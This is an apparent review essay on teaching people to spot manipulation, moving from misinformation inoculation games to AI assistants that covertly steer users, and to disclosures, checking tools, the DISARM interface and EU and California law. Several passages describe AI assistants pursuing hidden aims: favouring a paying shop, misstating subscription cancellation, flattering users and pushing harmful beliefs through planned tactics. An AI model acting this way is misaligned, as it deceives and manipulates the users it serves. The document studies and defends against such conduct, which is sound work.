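Inoculation is meant to teach people to recognize a manipulative tactic by showing them weakened examples of it in advance. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He proposed that people who had seen weak arguments against one of their beliefs would resist stronger ones later. Recent versions teach people about general manipulative tactics instead of defending a particular belief.

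In the browser game *Bad News*, players run a fake news operation for about 15 minutes. They try to gain followers without losing all their credibility, using six tactics that include impersonating people, stirring up emotion and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers three tactics used in misinformation about COVID-19. Players usually rate false headlines as less reliable afterwards.

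Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, asked whether players had learned to recognise false headlines or had just become more suspicious. They reanalysed data from five papers on the two games. Their measure of discrimination is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen true headline as more reliable than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Their measure of bias runs from −1, for people who call everything true, to 1, for people who call everything false. Three of the experiments show the pattern:

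| Experiment | Group | Discrimination, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 198 people | Played the game | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | Control | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 118 people | Played the game | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | Control | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 386 people | Played the game | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| | Control | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

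Players became clearly more suspicious in all three experiments. Their discrimination, or ability to tell true news from false, improved significantly only with *Go Viral!*, where the control group improved almost as much. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the study's true headlines came from major world events and the researchers had made up the false ones, so players may have been recognising familiar news.

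*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious in general.

The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this fairly convincing but has some doubts. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he points out that the 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so they may share a flaw that pooling them would not remove. For example, their false headlines might contain unrealistically clear signs of manipulation. He also notes that an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed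 News about the Bad News Game* (2023) likewise reports new data in which players became more suspicious, with little if any change in their ability to tell the two apart.

In an experiment that had stood out in favour of *Bad News*, Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people in India, and their discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, in the same order, so the second set may just have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and switched the two sets for half of them. Discrimination did not improve (p = 0.63), and people did not become significantly more suspicious. Each set contained only two true headlines, so it measured each person's discrimination crudely, and the experiment was too small to rule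 out a very small benefit.

A very small benefit is quite plausible. Most of the earlier *Bad News* results that Seabrooke and colleagues list lean towards better discrimination, usually by less than 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of that size could easily go undetected in an experiment with a few hundred people but show up in an analysis of 37,025. Some of the improvement may come from taking the same test twice.

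The studies may disagree about suspicion partly because Simchon and colleagues included videos as well as games. Videos also differ in their effects. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (2025), only one of three inoculation videos appeared to make people more distrustful of all relevant content. Sample size does not explain the disagreement, since several of the smaller experiments found large shifts towards suspicion.

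Feedback seems to help. In one experiment by Leder and colleagues, listed by Seabrooke and colleagues, some of the 2,558 participants did exercises with feedback as well as playing the game *Bad News*. Their ability to tell real news from fake improved by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played did not improve. Their suspicion also rose less, by 0.16 standard deviations compared with 0.35 for those who only played. In another experiment, with 882 people, feedback improved discrimination by 0.19 and made people slightly more trusting. A third, with 419 people, found no reliable change. The benefit came mainly from people recognising real news more accurately, which a training course that showed only manipulation would not teach.

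Inoculation may not work for AI assistants even if it works for headlines. People can judge most headlines one at a time, but a course for users of AI assistants would have to teach them to compare replies.

### A worked onboarding exercise

A training course might show people pairs of assistants, one with ordinary quirks and one that steers its user towards someone's interest. Because a single reply seldom shows that an assistant is steering, trainees would see four replies from each. The two sets would match in length, tone and number of oddities.

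| Oddity | Assistant with a quirk | Assistant that steers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested products | Recommends products from four shops | Recommends products from the same shop four times |
| Praise | Praises every plan, including plans to spend nothing | Praises plans to buy and is cool about plans to save |
| Wrong facts about a subscription | Makes cancelling sound harder twice and easier twice | Makes cancelling sound harder all four times |

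Before any mention of manipulation, the user reads the first pair and writes down anything that seems strange. She then learns that one of the assistants has a hidden aim, chooses which one, and says what she thinks it is steering her to do. The feedback gives the answer and points to the replies that reveal it. In the last pair, for instance, each assistant makes four mistakes about cancelling a subscription, but only one assistant's mistakes all favour the company that sells it.

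In the exercise, the user learns to ask "who gains if I accept this?" Someone gains from almost any purchase, so this question alone would make her suspicious of nearly everything. She therefore also asks whether the same party gained from earlier replies, and whether the advice would make sense if that party gained nothing.

Repeated recommendations of the same shop aren't always strong evidence that an assistant has a hidden aim. If an assistant with no hidden aim is equally likely to name any of ten shops, it will name the same one in four independent replies only one time in 1,000. But if half of all web pages about lamps recommend one large shop, and the assistant copies them, it will name that shop in all four replies about one time in 16. Good feedback would explain this difference.

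After several pairs, the exercise shows one assistant at a time, and most of them aren't manipulative. In a pair, the user knows that one assistant is manipulative and only has to pick it out, so she doesn't learn when to be suspicious. Some of the assistants that aren't manipulative should favour a single shop for a good reason, such as a user's request for the lowest price. The user then decides what to do with each reply, for example keeping the advice about light colours but ignoring the lamps.

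Each element has some support from earlier research, mostly from outside AI:

| Element | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of steering | Students recognised trick playing cards faster after seeing a few | A single card shows the whole trick |
| Failures that favour someone | Bahner and colleagues found that practice helped only with the same kind of failure | Users may meet a tactic they have not practised |
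| Feedback on innocent replies too | Leder and colleagues improved *Bad News* with feedback | The improvements were small |
| Several different tactics | Jiang and colleagues' software detected hidden goals better after training on varied examples | The software learned from thousands of examples |
| Asking who gains | People caught phishing emails when they remembered that phishing exists | Telling investors about a bank's interest did not help them |

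The exercise as a whole is untested, and its parts might not work together. For example, if people remember the question about who gains but forget the innocent examples, the question could undo the examples' benefit.

Novices and experienced users would probably need different versions of the training. Novices don't yet know how assistants normally behave, so they should first read some ordinary replies, including padded and flattering ones. Otherwise, they may find both assistants in a pair equally strange. They would also need more examples without manipulation, since they are likely to mistake every oddity for manipulation.

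An experienced user could skip the introduction to common quirks. Her early pairs should use the oddities she is most used to dismissing, because the aim is to break her habit of explaining them all in the same way. She could also review a month of her own conversations, which a novice wouldn't have, and note who would have gained from each recommendation. This would give her practice at connecting replies she originally read days apart.

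### A fair test of the exercise

Researchers could randomly assign both novices and experienced users to this exercise or to an equally long lesson on how assistants work. The test should then use topics, companies and at least one tactic that did not appear in the exercise. Each case needs two versions, one that steers the user and one that is equally odd but innocent, shown to different participants. This avoids the problem in the Indian experiment, where one set of headlines may have been easier than the other. The researchers should report false alarms as well as hits, to show whether the exercise only made people more suspicious.

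The test would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. They would need about 350 in each of four groups, or 1,400 in total, to detect a difference of that size between the benefit to novices and the benefit to experienced users. People who did not design the exercise should run at least one of the trials, given Stafford's concern about research groups that test their own methods.

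Participants should take the test perhaps a month after the exercise, without being reminded of it. Users will rarely need the question about who gains within an hour of training, so the training helps little if they forget the question that soon. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) analysed 42 inoculation studies, 35 of which measured the effects immediately.

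Finally, the researchers should observe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as behaviour, not as an attitude. In the Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues found that students' trust in the aid recovered while they continued to check it, so a questionnaire about trust alone would have suggested that the lesson's effect had faded. In a test of the exercise, participants could spend a small budget with help from an assistant that secretly promotes an inferior product. Someone who rejects all advice would pass that test, so other participants should get an honest assistant whose recommendation is worth taking.

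## Whether disclosure, warnings and checking tools help during use

People who take a training course must remember it when an assistant tries to manipulate them, perhaps months later. A notice or checking tool on the screen does not depend on memory, but it can help only if users read it and it tells them something useful about the reply.

### What a disclosure can tell the user

Disclosures give users different information, so they could help with different steps of detection. For the assistant that listed lamps, they might look like this:

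| What the user learns | Example | Step it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| She is talking to an AI | "You are chatting with an AI system" | Interpreting, if she had thought it was a person |
| The AI can make mistakes | "Check important information" | Noticing errors of fact and acting on them |
| It has a sponsor or objective | "A lighting shop pays for these recommendations" | Interpreting |
| Its behaviour has changed | "Since Monday, replies may include products" | Noticing |
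| This reply uses a particular tactic | "This reply plays on your worry about sleep" | Noticing and interpreting |

Someone who opens ChatGPT on purpose already knows it is an AI. A notice about its sponsor would tell her more, because it offers an explanation for the lamps that she might not have considered. A notice that the assistant's behaviour has changed would probably help experienced users most, since they know how it behaved before. OpenAI did not prominently announce the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

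A general notice that AI can make mistakes might make manipulation easier to miss, because it gives users an innocent explanation for anything odd, and the explanation comes from the company itself. The notice could keep trust higher than it should be, as an explanation of why an automated aid might err did in camouflage experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues. A user who has seen the notice under thousands of replies might dismiss signs of manipulation as the mistakes it warned her about.

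This is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by showing the notice to half of their participants and checking whether that half attributed a steering reply to error more often than the other half did.

### Labels and warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

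The message raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. People who saw the label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. Even at the lower end, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI was the author, so they had not simply overlooked it. Their previous experience with AI tools did not detectably change the label's effect.

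Ignoring the label may have been sensible, since a sound argument doesn't become worse because an AI wrote it. The messages relied on evidence, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in them.

Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another experiment, though, disclosure made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. People can think poorly of a message and still be influenced by it, so the results may conflict partly because some researchers ask people how persuasive a message is, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds.

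A warning about bias is more specific than a label about authorship. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested such a warning in their study of biased writing suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete tool that favoured testing and offered about 24 words at a time.

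People who used the AI writing tool ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position its suggestions supported than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward that position. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing influenced people less than using the tool did.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them about the tool's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their opinions.

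Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warning alerted people to a bias in the suggestions. Her description is probably more accurate because she led the study. If she is right, people knew that the tool was biased and still moved towards its position.

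One explanation is that the warning did not help participants notice anything in particular. According to Science News, about three-quarters of those with AI support called the AI's suggestions "reasonable and balanced". A warning can help people interpret a suggestion they find odd, but most of these participants seem to have found nothing odd.

### Tools for checking an answer

A checking tool takes more effort to use than a notice, but it also gives the user something to do. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether such a tool could offset the effect of a chatbot's conversational style. They recruited 477 people to try what was supposedly a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, and it replied with false information in a style that varied in how conversational it was. One reply claimed that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy.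 People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational.

The researchers also varied the checking tool. Some people had none, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the reply, and some of them were required to use it. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the people who had a choice used the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, not among those who just saw the icon.

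If the four groups were about equal in size, "nearly half" means fewer than 60 people. Those who chose to check may also have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may not account for the whole effect. A compulsory button avoids this problem in an experiment, but in daily use people might soon press it without reading the result.

The assistant gave only false information, so the experiment cannot show whether checking improved people's sensitivity or just made them more suspicious.

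Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on their existing attitudes than on the answer itself. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look things up freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked, while others never felt the need. Prior trust in chatbots was one of the attitudes that predicted their checking behavior.

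A warm manner made people agree with the chatbot more often when it was wrong. But people with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate in those cases, which counts slightly against the idea that familiarity makes users careless. People who consulted another AI were also more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The findings on literacy and consulting another AI are correlations, so they don't show that learning about chatbots or asking a second one would help everyone.

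People can still be wrong after checking an answer. *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* reports that users widely believed two deliberately false ChatGPT statements about medical symptoms, even though they had links to authoritative sources.

Fact-checking would not expose the manipulation in the reply about lamps, since everything in the reply may be true. A tool would have to show how the reply was meant to influence the user and why.

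### An interface that exposes manipulative tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that warns users about manipulation during a chat. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appears in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifying the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appears under every reply that uses a manipulative tactic.

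If the user clicks a tagged reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, explains how it might influence her, and describes the hidden aim it may serve. It also highlights other replies that use the same type of pressure. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows how many replies used a tactic and which hidden aims they served.

A summary might be especially useful to an experienced user who judges each oddity separately. If the assistant recommended a lamp, a fan and another product from the same shop over several days, she could see the connection in the summary.

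In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, one said the tags made the manipulation more apparent. This person had felt the chatbot pushing, "but I didn't know how." The hypothesis predicts this kind of unease in novices, but ten of the 12 used AI assistants at least weekly. People largely ignored a more detailed panel beside the conversation, and some found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with the summary.

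For the main experiment, the researchers recruited Americans online and analysed data from 488 of them. Each person sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot, asking for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful belief. Of the participants, 238 had DISARM and the other 250 had an ordinary chat window.

| Average result | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
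|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's belief, in points out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence, in points out of 100 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in the chatbot's intentions, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| How biased the advice seemed, out of 7 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

DISARM reduced the average shift by 78%, far more than the labels and warnings in the other experiments. It appeared during the conversation, pointed to particular phrases and revealed the chatbot's aim. Smith and colleagues tested these features together, so they could not tell which ones mattered. Some of the difference may also come from what people were willing to report, since someone who has just seen a series of manipulation tags may not want to admit that the chatbot changed her mind.

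The timing of the disclosure seems to have mattered. After the final belief ratings, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim and asked them to rate the advice again. People who had used the ordinary window lowered their ratings, but still rated the advice higher than people who had used DISARM. This suggests that learning about manipulation afterwards does not fully undo the impression it made, although the researchers did not measure beliefs again after the disclosure.

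Even with DISARM, people showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They argued with the content of the chatbot's advice in 28.4% and confronted it about its motives in only 4.6%. People who went along with the chatbot more often also tended to shift further towards the belief it promoted (r = 0.28). This does not show that arguing protected the others, because someone who already finds the advice convincing has less reason to argue.

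The biggest obstacle to using DISARM outside an experiment is that it relied on the chatbot's plans. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden aim to use, if any, and the interface took its tags from that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to share such a plan, and if the manipulation came from training, there might not be one.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels matched theirs only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.01 to 0.11).

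The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so nobody knows how often DISARM would make people reject good advice. If manipulation is rare, most tags could be false alarms. For example, if 1% of replies were manipulative and a detector tagged 80% of those and 10% of the rest, more than nine out of ten tags would be wrong.

People had good reason to distrust the manipulative chatbot, but the experience also affected their view of other assistants. By the end of the study, after everyone had learned about the manipulation, trust in AI had fallen in both groups. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. This loss of trust could usefully correct their expectations or lead them to distrust all AI assistants, depending on which ones they use.

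### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed some of the act's requirements for high-risk systems. But the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*).

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Chen (2026) in *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*. Because of the exception for obvious cases, a company may not have to tell users of a well-known assistant anything they don't already know.

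Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks are for software to read, so they do not help someone wondering about a list of lamps.

Article 4 originally required companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support" it. The new wording, in force since 27 July 2026, does not require companies to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains that the duty covers staff and others who use AI on a company's behalf, such as contractors. Article 4 does not require a company to train its customers.

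Article 5 comes closest to addressing manipulation itself. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. Selling someone a $19.99 night light she doesn't need would hardly count as significant harm, but steering her savings into a bad investment might. The Omnibus kept this ban and added two others, which have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

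California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship with them, but not bots that companies use only for customer service. As enacted, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always make this disclosure and repeat it at least every three hours during continued use.

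The rules cover the different disclosures as follows:

| What the user learns | AI Act, Articles 4, 5 and 50 | California's Senate Bill 243 |
|---|---|---|
| She is talking to an AI | Required by Article 50 unless obvious | Required if she could be misled, and for known minors |
| The AI can make mistakes | Not required | Not required |
| It has a sponsor or objective | Not required | Not required |
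| Its behaviour has changed | Not required | Not required |
| This reply uses a particular tactic | Not required, though Article 5 bans some harmful tactics | Not required |

Other laws fill part of the gap. For example, EU consumer law can treat it as misleading if a trader hides the commercial purpose of a message and this affects what people buy. That could apply to a shop that paid for the list of lamps.

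These AI laws therefore concentrate on disclosing that an assistant is an AI, which is the disclosure that reveals least to regular users about manipulation. Users who know that they are talking to an AI still don't know why it recommends a particular shop. The disclosure can be valuable for other reasons, such as preventing a lonely person from believing that a chatbot is human.

### The costs of relying on disclosure

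People may stop noticing a warning they see often. Experienced users have seen the standard notices most, so they are probably the most likely to ignore them. Smith and colleagues cite research on how people become used to security warnings, and limited DISARM to one compulsory interruption partly because repeated warnings could become a burden. Their experiment lasted only one session, so the tags might work less well after a month. A tag that appears only when something is wrong should stay noticeable longer than a notice under every reply, unless most of the tags are false alarms.

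Warnings can also make people distrust good answers. Some participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Checking every answer takes little effort with six questions but a lot for somebody who asks an assistant dozens of questions a day.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The disclosures in the experiments on index funds and chatbot adverts did not have these effects, but they did little good. The index fund disclosure did not change people's choices, and many users overlooked the advert disclosure.

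Another objection to disclosure is that it makes users responsible for protecting themselves. A company could keep a manipulative assistant, add a warning and blame anyone who failed to heed it. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They argue that when a user objects or asks for a balanced view, the system should drop its hidden aim or hand the conversation to an assistant without one. Sometimes the safest choice is to leave, but participants in their experiment could not do so until they had sent seven messages.

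None of these objections justifies keeping a sponsor secret. A company that accepts money from a shop knows about the payment, so it can disclose it beside each recommendation without detection tools or false alarms. Some users will ignore the disclosure, but others will have the explanation they lacked, and journalists and regulators can check whether it is accurate.

Disclosure is harder when manipulation arises from training, because the company may not know about it. OpenAI would have had to recognise the flattery in its GPT-4o update before it could warn users about it.
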